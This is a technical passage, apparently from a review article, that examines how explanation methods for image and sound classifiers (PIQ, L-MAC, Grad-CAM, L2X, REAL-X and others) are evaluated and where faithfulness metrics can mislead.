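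Paissan and colleagues also computed the Fréchet Inception distance, a measure from image generation that compares two collections of images using a separate network trained on photographs. PIQ did best on digits with 0.03, against 0.16 for L2I and 0.20 for Grad-CAM. But the calculation doesn't use the classifier and measures whether the explanations look like the original images, so it is a measure of plausibility.

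### From superimposed pictures to superimposed sounds

The same team later scored explanations of sound mixtures directly. Sound classifiers commonly work on a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing the sound's energy. An explanation method for images can therefore produce a mask for a spectrogram, and software can turn the masked spectrogram back into sound.

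Two overlapping sounds are often easier to separate than two digits in the middle of a frame. In one of Paissan and colleagues' examples, a cat meows while someone claps. The clapping lies mostly in the lower half of the spectrogram, and PIQ removes it while keeping the higher tones of the meow. Wherever only one sound has energy, the spectrogram of the mixture looks almost like that sound's own. Where the sounds overlap, their spectrograms don't exactly add, because sound waves can partly cancel.

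Parekh and colleagues had already mixed sounds when they introduced L2I, but only as examples to listen to. They computed their faithfulness score on unmixed recordings from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips of 50 kinds of sound. At the loosest setting, removing L2I's explanation lowered the class probability by a median of 0.11, while removing a similar number of random templates lowered it by less than 0.0001. They used the median because removal can leave artifacts that affect the classifier unpredictably. They declined to compare this score with those of attribution methods because each kind of method removes features differently, though later studies did make that comparison.

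### How L-MAC trains on the classifier's response

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, presented a trained explainer called L-MAC. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the recording and note the predicted class.
2. Pass the classifier's four deepest sets of features to a decoder, which outputs a mask $M$ for the spectrogram $X$.
3. Give the kept part, $M \odot X$, to the classifier.
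4. Give the removed part, $(1-M) \odot X$, to the classifier as well.
5. Adjust the decoder so that the kept part supports the original prediction and the removed part doesn't.

The classifier itself stays fixed. In symbols, the decoder minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\, L\big(f(M \odot X), \hat c\big) - \lambda_{\text{out}}\, L\big(f((1-M) \odot X), \hat c\big) + R(M),$$

where $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability given to $\hat c$, the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms, and $R$ penalises large masks. The target is the classifier's own prediction, not the correct label, so L-MAC can learn to explain mistakes.

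On the three-pixel mixture, with both $\lambda$ values equal to 1 and no size penalty, the first picture gives 0.12 − 1.24 = −1.13 after rounding. The whole mixture gives −0.43 and the second picture +1.13, so the correct picture scores best on this objective. The first picture and its first pixel score the same without the size penalty, which favours the single pixel. PIQ's loss, by contrast, doesn't involve the classifier's output.

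### Results on mixed sounds

Paissan and colleagues trained L-MAC on ESC-50 recordings with added background noise, then tested it on mixtures of two ESC-50 recordings. According to *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024), the dominant sound in these mixtures is 5 decibels louder than the other. If the two recordings start out equally loud, that corresponds to mixing weights of about 0.64 and 0.36.

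| Method | Average increase | Average drop | Average gain | Faithfulness score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 60.6% | 4.8% | 35.9% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.1% | 17.6% | 7.5% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| L2I | 5.0% | 25.7% | 1.0% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4% | 31.2% | 0.0% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

L-MAC's explanations made the classifier more confident in its original answer for six mixtures in ten, as should happen if a mask removes the competing sound. Some of the other methods had little chance of doing well, because raw importance scores make a poor mask when most of them are close to zero, even if they rank the evidence correctly. In a related test with white noise, the integrated gradients mask kept about 1% of the spectrogram on average, compared with 6% for L-MAC and 18% for Grad-CAM.

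Grad-CAM's fidelity of 0.00 must be wrong, because it contradicts the rest of its row. Dividing the average gain of 7.46 by the average increase of 14.12 shows that, where confidence rose, it rose by an average of 53% of the available room. In each mixture, the final probability is at least as large as the fraction of the room gained, so in some of them the predicted class must have ended above 0.5 and become the top class again. The lowest fidelity consistent with these figures is about 0.8%, which would round to 0.01.

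Grad-CAM's true fidelity is probably much higher than the 0.00 that Mancini and colleagues reprinted without comment. When Paissan and colleagues applied the masks to the mel spectrogram, the compressed version that the classifier takes as input, Grad-CAM's fidelity on the same kind of mixtures was 0.69. With speech added to the recordings instead of a second ESC-50 clip, it was 0.73. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports 0.52 for Grad-CAM on ESC-50 without added noise and 0.54 with white noise.

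L-MAC's advantage was also smaller on a second collection, UrbanSound8k. On mixtures of its recordings, Grad-CAM and L-MAC scored almost the same on fidelity (0.86 and 0.85) and average drop (9.7% and 9.6%). L-MAC still had a higher average gain (20.0% against 6.4%), and its masks kept 24% of the spectrogram on average, compared with 60% for Grad-CAM. A mask that keeps more of the spectrogram is more likely to preserve the prediction, so fidelity is hard to interpret without the mask's size.

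*LMAC-TD* describes a successor to L-MAC that produces sound directly and uses part of SepFormer, a network for separating overlapping sounds. On the ESC-50 mixtures, its main version scored higher than L-MAC on fidelity (0.87 compared with 0.81) but lower on average gain (21.2% compared with 35.9%).

An averaging error probably explains much of the successor's apparently far larger improvement on single sounds with background noise, where fidelity rises from L-MAC's 0.42 to 0.91. On complexity and sparseness, two measures of how spread out a mask is, the older methods' scores for these sounds are almost exactly half their scores for mixtures. Integrated gradients, for example, has a complexity of 5.11 on single sounds and 10.22 on mixtures, and a sparseness of 0.43 and 0.87. The successor's scores don't show this halving. If the error also halved L-MAC's fidelity, its real value on single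 sounds was about 0.84.

### What listeners preferred

Most listening studies compared these methods with L2I. Parekh and colleagues themselves asked 15 people to compare L2I with SLIME, a version of LIME for sound, on street recordings from New York. Listeners preferred L2I for music, dogs and alarm signals, and SLIME for machinery impacts. In Paissan and colleagues' 2023 study, 22 people rated PIQ and L2I on eight mixtures, four from L2I's website and four new ones. On average, they preferred PIQ for both sets.

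In the L-MAC study, 15 listeners rated explanations from 0 to 100. They saw the predicted class, which some of the people who rated picture mixtures may not have known. On the four mixtures from L2I's website, L-MAC averaged 59.1 and L2I averaged 55.1. On five randomly chosen new mixtures, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and L2I averaged 50.8.

The researchers also fine-tuned L-MAC by rewarding masked sounds that stayed close to the original recording. They applied this reward only where the mask already resembled the target sound, and one version used a stricter threshold for that resemblance. The first column below covers the five new mixtures, and the other two cover the full set of ESC-50 mixtures:

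| Method | Listener rating | Average increase | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 64.0 | 60.6% | 0.81 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 37.6% | 0.70 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned with stricter threshold | 67.2 | 45.9% | 0.74 |
| L2I | 50.8 | 5.0% | 0.35 |

Fine-tuning raised the listeners' ratings slightly, by about three points, and lowered the automatic scores considerably. With 15 listeners and five mixtures, the rise could be chance, but the ratings clearly didn't fall with the scores. Listeners were asked to consider sound quality as well as whether the explanation matched the class, so a cleaner recording could get a higher rating without being more faithful. In *LMAC-TD*, 19 listeners rated nine recordings under similar instructions and preferred the two versions of the successor that drew most on the classifier's features.

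### Useless explanations that score well

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, had already exposed a serious weakness in average drop and average increase. They built a fake method that keeps the entire image except the pixel in the top-left corner. On the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, with the VGG-16 network, it beat every real method they tested:

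| Method | Average drop | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fake method | 0.15% | 45.5% |
| Score-CAM | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 5.9% |

Removing one corner pixel changes the class probability by a tiny amount, and raises it nearly as often as it lowers it. Average increase counts every rise equally, however small. Keeping that pixel too would leave the input unchanged, so the score would drop from 45.5% to zero.

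Paissan and colleagues included a mask of all ones as a control in some of their sound tests. It scored zero for average increase and 1 for fidelity, and its faithfulness score on ESC-50 with white noise was slightly higher than L-MAC's, 0.34 to 0.33. But a mask that removed just one pixel might have reached an average increase near 50%, which makes L-MAC's 60.6% on mixtures look less impressive. L-MAC's average gain of 35.9% is stronger evidence, because a nearly unchanged input can't raise the classifier's confidence by much.

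Poppi and colleagues proposed combining average drop with two other measures, one of which penalises large masks, and the combined score exposed their fake method. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a map that is 0.5 almost everywhere still scores well. This map dims the picture evenly, which halves the apparent size of the mask but leaves the content recognisable. On a mixture it would dim both components equally, so it would usually keep the predicted class without distinguishing between them.

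Domeniconi and colleagues also compared the scores with known answers. They placed coloured shapes on busy backgrounds that carried no information about the class, and trained networks to about 99% accuracy. Of the scores they tested, average drop had the weakest correlation with how well a map matched the shape.

Researchers have not agreed on how to handle the known flaw in average drop and average increase. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) omits both scores because of it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) still reports them, averaging the results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements for the removed regions.

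Which method counts as "more faithful" can also depend on the score. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, integrated gradients has a higher faithfulness score than Grad-CAM (0.21 to 0.14) but a lower fidelity score (0.22 to 0.52). This could happen if a few scattered points strongly affect the classifier's output but aren't enough for it to recognise the sound.

### Masked inputs are unfamiliar too

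All five scores come from running the classifier on an altered input. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the odd appearance of what remains. A mixture is already unlike the training data, and masking can make it even less similar, or more similar if the mask isolates one component.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, 2024) measured how much this matters for deletion, a related score that blacks out pixels in order of importance and tracks the class probability. Lower scores are meant to be better, but random maps averaged 0.302 and Grad-CAM 0.310 over 15 combinations of dataset and network, so deletion rated the random maps above Grad-CAM. Nieradzik and colleagues argue that average drop and average increase share this fault because they also black out much of the image.

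Their alternative changes each pixel by only one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that most damages the prediction, then undoes the changes in order of importance. It ranked random maps last and an edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations, whereas deletion ranked random maps last in only two. The new score calculates its changes from the gradient, so it may favour the top-ranked methods, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, which also use the gradient.

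Filling removed regions with black is less of a problem for handwritten digits, whose background is already black, but erasing part of a stroke can still turn an 8 into something like a 3. For sound, zeros mean complete silence at some frequencies, which is rare in real recordings with background noise. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the results of such tests also depend on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

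Retraining can avoid the problem. Paissan and colleagues removed the parts of each spectrogram that L-MAC ranked highest and trained a new classifier on what remained, so the masked spectrograms resembled its training data. Accuracy fell faster than after random removal. This shows that L-MAC identifies information that is useful for the task, but not that the original classifier used that information.

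### When the training goal is also the test

L-MAC has an advantage on these scores whatever the mask colour, because it is trained to produce masks that keep the predicted class likely and leave little evidence for it in the rest of the input. Fidelity, average increase, average drop and average gain measure the first outcome, and the faithfulness score measures the second. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are not trained for either. The test recordings were not in L-MAC's training data, so it didn't succeed by memorising them, but the comparison mostly shows that a method can be trained to get the desired response from the classifier.

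A mask could score well without showing how the classifier reached its original answer. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised one such score directly and then examined the network's hidden layers. It reports that the classifier can give high confidence to completely black inputs, and notes that these scores don't measure whether the classifier processes the altered input through the same internal steps as the original.

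The mask network in L-MAC's successor normally receives a blend of the classifier's features and the encoded recording. Mancini and colleagues also tested a version that received only the recording. Once trained, this version used nothing from the classifier when it explained a sound, much like VIBI. On mixtures it still reached a fidelity of 0.82 and a faithfulness score of 0.42, about the same as L-MAC's 0.81 and 0.39, but its average gain was much lower, at 9.3%. The classifier did guide its training, so the result isn't independent of the classifier, but removing all information about how the classifier had processed that particular recording barely affected two of the five scores.

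Mixtures allow a stronger check because the tester has both component sounds. The tester could use the removal test to find which sound was decisive, then compare the mask with that sound and see how much gain a perfect separation would achieve. None of the five scores uses the component sounds in this way.

Some of the 2026 work on sound does use known sources. *TRACE* (2026) asks a model whether a recording contains a certain sound, estimates how much each stretch of time contributed to the answer, and measures how much of that contribution falls on the sound and how much on distractors. *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (2026) uses artificial soundscapes in which each sound's start and end times are known, and finds that integrated gradients gives meaningful information about when a sound occurs. It also notes that existing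 benchmarks mostly use isolated sounds instead of overlapping ones.

Knowing where the named sound is doesn't show what the classifier used, though. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trains some classifiers on recordings in which applause always comes with laughter, and others on applause without it. A classifier from the first group may predict "applause" because it detects laughter. A mask that isolated the clapping would then sound right to listeners and match the label, but it would be the wrong explanation for the prediction.

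## Whether a trained explainer can pass by drawing the predicted class

PIQ receives the predicted class as an input and has learned from thousands of clean images what each class looks like. If the classifier predicts "0", PIQ might draw a convincing 0 regardless of what the classifier relied on. The drawing would match the prediction, people would recognise it, and the classifier would probably label it 0 as well. PIQ could then do best in the visual comparison, the human ratings and the fidelity scores without being faithful to the classifier.

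Even a very crude explainer can pass this way. Suppose it stores the clean example of each class as a fixed mask and multiplies every mixture by the mask for the predicted class. It uses no information about the classifier except that prediction. In the three-pixel example, the mixture (0.7, 1.0, 0.3) becomes (0.7, 1.0, 0), and the probability of class A rises from 0.77 to 0.89. On all five automatic scores, this explainer does exactly as well as an explanation that separates the first picture perfectly.

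### What PIQ works from

PIQ is more elaborate than a stencil because it chooses codes using the classifier's features as well as the predicted class. But it trains on clean digits, where the predicted class almost always matches the only object in the image. It could therefore learn to draw either the parts of the image that support the class or a typical member of the class with roughly the right slant and width. Both rules give the same picture on a clean digit, so the training loss doesn't favour either.

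For digits and drawings, PIQ outputs only a mask, so no pixel can become brighter than it was in the mixture. For clothing, the decoder's image is itself the explanation, so it can contain a sleeve or a collar that neither garment has.

### How a mask can carry the answer

A mask can reveal a prediction even if it keeps almost none of the image. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST to keep one pixel per image. L2X jointly trains a selector network, which receives the whole image and chooses pixels, and a predictor network, which names the digit from the chosen pixels. With one pixel, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

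The selector can encode the digit in the position of a single pixel, whose brightness alone couldn't identify the digit that reliably. It classifies the full image, then selects one location for a 3 and another for a 7. Because the two networks train together, the predictor learns which digit each location stands for.

Jethani and colleagues proved that training a method to maximise accuracy while penalising large selections rewards it for encoding the predicted class in its selection. If the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the method does best by choosing at most one pixel. MNIST meets the pixel condition, with 784 pixels and ten classes. An empty selection can also encode a class, and one method in their experiments selected few or no pixels for 1s and 7s.

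This result is directly relevant to VIBI because L2X is VIBI without the compression term. VIBI also trains its approximator alongside its explainer, so the approximator's agreement with the classifier doesn't prove that the selected patches contain the evidence.

PIQ receives the class as a label and can draw it as a digit, which both people and the classifier already recognize. It can therefore convey the class without a secret code, even though it has no partner network that could learn one and its loss rewards redrawing the image rather than communicating the class.

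### Random masks as a remedy

To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the class, and the evaluator has to use their values. The tester then gives the evaluator the pixels that an explanation method selected.

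Their own explanation method, REAL-X, builds the same idea into training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector has to find a small set of pixels that this predictor can use. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains both networks together. INVASE is an earlier joint method that chooses how many pixels to keep for each image. The results on MNIST were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
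|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls to about chance. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is the best evidence that joint training causes the problem, since the two methods are otherwise similar. Codes may not explain INVASE's fall, because it tended to select nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

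EVAL-X is weak on very small selections because it trains on images with half the pixels hidden at random. These images nearly always have 350 to 430 visible pixels, so an image with one visible pixel is far outside its training data. EVAL-X also favours REAL-X, whose predictor trains the same way. Neither point could plausibly explain a fall from 96.0% to 11.4%.

Retraining a classifier on masked images, as in one of the L-MAC tests, is not a substitute because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, the new classifier can learn the code too.

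However, EVAL-X would not settle the question about PIQ. It can catch selections that only a partner network can interpret, but not an accurate drawing of a digit whose strokes the classifier ignored. If PIQ keeps the ring of a 0, those pixels do indicate a 0, so a good evaluator will predict 0 from them.

### Later work on leaking masks

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies a subtler leak. In three of its artificial datasets, the sign of one feature, $X_{11}$, determines which of ten other features set the class, so $X_{11}$ matters for every example. But INVASE and L2X replace hidden features with 0, so the selector can hide $X_{11}$ whenever it is positive, and the predictor can learn that a value of exactly 0 means "positive". The explanation then omits an essential feature half the time, with no loss of accuracy.

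The experimental results were close to that prediction. INVASE marked $X_{11}$ as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and the new method, Hide&Seek, both had a median of 100%.

Hide&Seek prevents the leak by replacing hidden values with random ones from the data. If $m_j$ is the mask value for feature $j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from that feature's values across the dataset, the predictor receives

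$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j.$$

No special value marks a feature as hidden, so the selector and predictor can safely train together. This fully prevents leaks only if the replacement values also fit the features that remain. Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately, which on an image would produce speckle instead of strokes. Ellinson and colleagues found no leak in artificial data with strongly correlated features, but a network may detect speckle more easily than mismatched values in that data.

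They also compared explanations of handwritten 3s and 8s, marking the four most important patches of 3×3 pixels in each image. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the arcs on the left, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks. The patches from INVASE and SHAP varied less from image to image, and LIME failed to find the important ones. They compared the patches by eye, and the methods didn't all explain the same model. SHAP explained a tree-based model, LIME explained a separate neural network, and the other three explained their own predictors.

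PIQ's digit explanations can show the strokes of a 3 but not the empty space on its left, which is part of the evidence that the digit is a 3 and not an 8. That space is black, and multiplying a black pixel by any mask leaves it black.

### How far PIQ's design answers the objection

The best reply to the objection is that PIQ's codes come from the classifier's own features. Paissan and colleagues provide some support for this in a preliminary experiment with a classifier that can give more than one answer. They placed up to two digits at random on a 280×280-pixel canvas, and PIQ's masks fell on the right digits. A class label doesn't include a digit's position, so the features must have guided the masks. This rules out a fixed mask for each class, at least for this version of PIQ.

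However, the features describe the whole image, and the classifier's last two layers then determine which parts of that description affect the decision. PIQ's only information about those layers is the predicted class.

A second classifier could have the same convolutional layers as the original but final layers that use only the top row of the 4×4 grid. That row depends on the top 16 of the image's 28 pixel rows, so the pixels below them cannot affect the classifier's answer. If the two classifiers give the same answers on PIQ's training images and on a particular mixture, PIQ gets identical features, classes and targets from both. With the same random starting point, it returns identical explanations. If it draws a complete 0, the bottom of the ring is certainly wrong for the second classifier.

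In practice the two classifiers would disagree on some images, which would change PIQ's training a little. But the loss would still reward drawing the whole digit.

The other reply, that a mask can't add strokes, is true for digits and drawings. It prevents PIQ from showing a complete 0 in a mixture of a 1 and a 4. But when the predicted class matches one of the components, the mixture contains all of that digit's strokes, and PIQ can keep them whether or not the classifier used them. The restriction matters only when the requested digit is missing from the mixture, and it doesn't apply to clothing.

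### Requesting the losing class

A tester can find out how much PIQ depends on the label by changing the label and keeping the features the same. This is possible because the explainer in Subakan and Paissan's published code takes the features and the label as separate inputs. For example, if the classifier predicts 0 for a mixture of a 0 and a 7, the tester can change the label to 7.

If PIQ returns a 7 as clean as its 0, it can separate either digit on request, and the clean 0 doesn't explain why the classifier predicted 0. The label already shows that the classifier predicted 0, so a tester can't count a match between the drawing and the predicted class as a success. PIQ could still be useful, since Grad-CAM can also explain any class and its inventors considered that a strength.

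If the 7 instead comes out faint or broken, and becomes clearer as its mixing weight rises, the output follows the strength of the evidence. The stencil would fail this test. For class B in the three-pixel mixture, it returns (0, 1.0, 0.3). The classifier gives this output a 0.71 probability of being B, even though it did not predict B for the mixture.

Paissan and colleagues came closest to this control in their large-canvas experiment. They requested each of two digits in turn, and PIQ returned the right one each time. But the classifier had predicted both classes, the digits in their examples didn't overlap, and PIQ's loss had an extra term to keep the two explanations distinct. The result therefore doesn't show what PIQ would do when asked for the digit that the classifier didn't predict in an overlapping pair.

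### Requesting a class that isn't there

A stricter control is to request a 4 from the mixture of a 0 and a 7. PIQ cannot indicate that there is no 4. At every position it takes the nearest code for the requested class, however distant, and doesn't pass the distance to the decoder.

The tester should look at the mask before PIQ multiplies the input by it, because the multiplication removes any strokes that aren't in the mixture. A complete 4 in the mask would show that PIQ draws the digit from the label. The tester could also record the distance from the features to their nearest codes. If the distances are much larger for 4 than for 0 and 7, they contain information about the absence of a 4 that PIQ's picture doesn't show.

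Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, tried an absent-digit control years earlier with a different kind of network. Their network ends with ten capsules, one for each digit. Each capsule is a group of neurons that together output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction represents properties such as slant and stroke thickness. A decoder can draw a digit from one capsule's vector while the other nine are set to zero.

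They trained the network on pairs of overlapping digits, each shifted by up to four pixels. The digits' bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. Unlike PIQ's mixtures, these images kept both digits at full brightness and capped the summed pixel values at 1. The network misclassified about 5% of the test pairs, compared with 8.1% for an ordinary convolutional network.

When Sabour and colleagues requested a digit that was in the image, the decoder could draw it separately from the other digit. They also showed two examples in which they requested an absent digit. The decoder could not draw a 7 from an image of a 5 and a 0, or a 0 from an image of an 8 and a 1, even though an 8 contains loops. They concluded that the network doesn't simply fit every digit to the ink, because the digits present already account for the ink.

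The training loss suggests a simpler explanation. For a capsule with output $v$, the loss is

$$\begin{cases}\max(0,\; 0.9 - \lVert v \rVert)^2 & \text{if the digit is present,}\\[2pt] 0.5\,\max(0,\; \lVert v \rVert - 0.1)^2 & \text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore pushes the vectors of absent digits below a length of 0.1. Vectors this short give the decoder little to draw from, whatever their direction. The failure to draw a 7 shows that the classifier had detected its absence, but the decoder might still draw a 7 if given a longer vector.

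A later experiment fits this explanation. *An Efficient Agreement Mechanism in CapsNets By Pairwise Product* (Zhao, Wang and Huang, 2020) repeated the test with a capsule network that rescales each vector to length 1 before decoding, so length can no longer signal that a digit is absent. This network classified 94.5% of test pairs correctly, much like the original, but Zhao and colleagues report that it could fit digits that were not in the image. The two networks also differ in their layers and decoders, and both findings rest on a few printed examples, so the rescaling is a likely but unproven cause of the difference.

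PIQ is more like the second network, because it also discards how well the features match the requested class. It is at a further disadvantage because its features come from before the classifier's decision, whereas a capsule's vector is part of the final output. Unlike both capsule networks, PIQ also never trained on overlapping objects.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

Another control is to damage the classifier and see whether the explanation changes. In the L-MAC study, Paissan and colleagues replaced the sound classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and measured how similar each new mask was to the original. L-MAC's masks became less focused, and their similarity to the originals fell quickly once the randomisation reached the fifth convolutional block, while Grad-CAM's maps stayed practically the same.

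This shows that L-MAC's masks depend on the classifier's features. It is weaker evidence that the masks are faithful, because the decoder was trained on one particular set of features and would produce poor masks from almost any others. The decoder also doesn't take the class scores as input, so randomising only the final layer, which computes those scores, would change the classifier's predictions but not L-MAC's mask.

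Grad-CAM's result looks worse, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection about clean digits may apply here too if most of a recording's energy is in one region. A mixture of two sounds in different frequency ranges would be a better test, because a map that followed the trained classifier should favour one of them.

VIBI would fail this control automatically, because its explainer doesn't use the classifier after training.

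For PIQ, the tester would need to hold the label fixed, because a classifier with random weights in its convolutional layers might predict a different class, and that alone would change PIQ's mask. With the label fixed at 0, the features from those layers would no longer contain anything the classifier had learned about digits. If the mask still looked like a 0, the shape would have to come from the decoder and the codes for that class.

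## Overlays in which the informative pixels are known in advance

Some researchers decide in advance which pixels will carry the class information, so they do not have to find out afterwards which component the classifier needed, as they would with a mixture of two digits. They add a small shape or a watermark to a background, train a classifier on thousands of these overlays, and check whether explanations highlight what they added. The classifier is usually tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, which also avoids most of the problems with off-distribution inputs.

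### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark and colleagues built the XAI-TRIS benchmark from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes in the game Tetris. In three of its four tasks, they added a T or an L (or both) to a background:

$$x = \alpha\cdot\text{signal} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{background}.$$

Each dataset contains 40,000 images of 64×64 pixels. The background is white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together; or a greyscale photograph. Smoothed noise creates suppressors, because a classifier can use pixels beside the shape to cancel the noise inside it. Three backgrounds and four tasks make twelve datasets:

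| Task | What determines the class | α for white, smoothed and photographic backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | 0.03, 0.02, 0.1 |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape rescales the background instead of adding to it | 0.64, 0.04, 0.3 |
| Moving | A smaller T or L in any position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | 0.575, 0.375, 0.6 |
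| Two-shape | Whether a T and an L have the same sign | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |

Clark and colleagues chose each α so that the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy. These values are not comparable with the mixing weights of two digits, because the team first rescaled the shapes and the backgrounds to have the same total energy (the sum of squared pixel values). The T in the linear task covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels, so at equal weights its pixels would be about four times as strong as the background. At α = 0.03 they are only about an eighth as strong as the white noise. The moving shape covers just 64 pixels, and at α = 0.575 it is about eleven times as strong as the noise. (These estimates ignore a slight blurring of the shapes.)

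The benchmark covers a single-layer linear classifier for the linear task, a fully connected network, and a convolutional network. Clark and colleagues ran sixteen explanation methods on these models, including LIME, integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP. They also scored four controls that ignore the classifier: two edge filters, a random map, and the image itself used as a map.

The right answer is the set of pixels that the shape covers. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, this set includes the pixels at both possible positions in every image, because an empty space at the bottom right is as informative as a T at the top left.

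### Three scores for a map

Let $k$ be the number of marked pixels. XAI-TRIS compares them with the absolute values of the importance scores in three ways:

- Precision is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that are marked.
- The earth mover's distance treats importance as a pile of earth and measures how far it would have to travel to cover the marked pixels evenly. The score is 1 minus that cost, divided by the longest distance in the image.
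- Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on marked pixels.

A perfect map scores 1 on each measure. Importance mass accuracy is the only measure that never penalises a map for leaving out marked pixels. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a proposed platform for such benchmarks, includes it because a classifier may need only part of a shape.

The earlier three-pixel example shows how much the choice of marked pixels matters. In the mixture (0.7, 1.0, 0.3), the three pixels contribute 1.4, 0 and −0.3 to the score for class A. The table compares these exact contributions with a map that copies the brightness values. The tester could mark pixels 1 and 2, which contain the ink of the decisive picture, or pixels 1 and 3, the only ones that differ between the two classes.

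| Marked pixels | Map | Precision | Earth mover's score | Importance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Exact contributions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1 and 2 | Brightness | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 3 | Exact contributions | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the tester marks the decisive picture, an explanation that copies the brightness does better than a correct explanation of the classifier on all three scores. If the tester marks the informative pixels instead, the correct explanation does better on two of the scores. It still does worse on the earth mover's score, which favors evenly spread importance even when the true contributions are uneven.

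### Edge filters against explanation methods

No explanation method was best throughout XAI-TRIS. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, as Clark and colleagues had expected because of the suppressors. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, one of the two edge filters, beat nearly every explanation method in the moving and two-shape tasks. The methods did better on precision, where most beat the controls in most combinations of task and classifier.

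PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which try to recover the signal rather than the classifier's weights, did best in the two-shape task but poorly when the shapes moved. Clark and colleagues suggest that these methods learn the complete pattern for both classes. In the two-shape task, both shapes are in the same places in every image, so a method that memorised them could score well without using the input. A trained explainer can pass a mixture test in the same way, by drawing the predicted class.

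Gjølbye and colleagues later tested their method, PatternLocal, on three of the four tasks. They used separate images to tune every adjustable method against the known informative pixels, which is impossible when those pixels are unknown. PatternLocal did best overall in the two-shape and moving tasks, but edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise, probably because the shapes have crisp outlines.

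The filters lost this advantage on brain scans with softer, artificial lesions, where integrated gradients had the lowest earth mover's error (0.101) and two other explanation methods had errors of 0.102 and 0.103. The Laplace filter (0.131) and PatternLocal (0.166) did worse. But integrated gradients placed only about 11% of its importance on the lesions. PatternLocal scored best when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the regions that a method gave an importance above 0.9.

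If suppressors cause the errors on smoothed noise, removing the correlations between pixels should reduce them. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on 8×8 versions of the images, with new classifiers trained each time. Three of the transformations brought the average scores nearly up to the level for white noise, although the gains varied between explanation methods.

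Their mathematical analysis of a two-feature problem gave a different ranking, in which those three transformations left the suppressor with a non-zero weight in the best classifier. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict, reduced that weight to zero, but it was one of the two least effective transformations on the images. The gains on images may therefore have another cause. Removing correlations shrinks broad, smooth variations in the background, which could have made the sharp-edged shapes stand out more.

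### A watermark that is informative, useless or new

In a 2026 watermark study, Clark and colleagues tested whether maps follow what a network has learned or what stands out in the picture. They re-examined a well-known 2019 result in which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark when a network had to tell horses from cars. LRP passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Many people took the result as evidence that LRP can reveal when a network relies on a shortcut.

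Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each reduced to 128×128 pixels, and added a translucent logo with text near the top of some of them. They trained networks in three settings:

- The watermark was on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so it was informative.
- It was on half of each, so it carried no information about the class.
- It was on none of the training images, so it was new to the network in testing.

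The networks from the first setting used the watermark. They scored 0.92 (0.5 is guessing) on test images with the same 80/20 pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the watermark on half of the cat images and half of the dog images scored 0.89 on both kinds of test.

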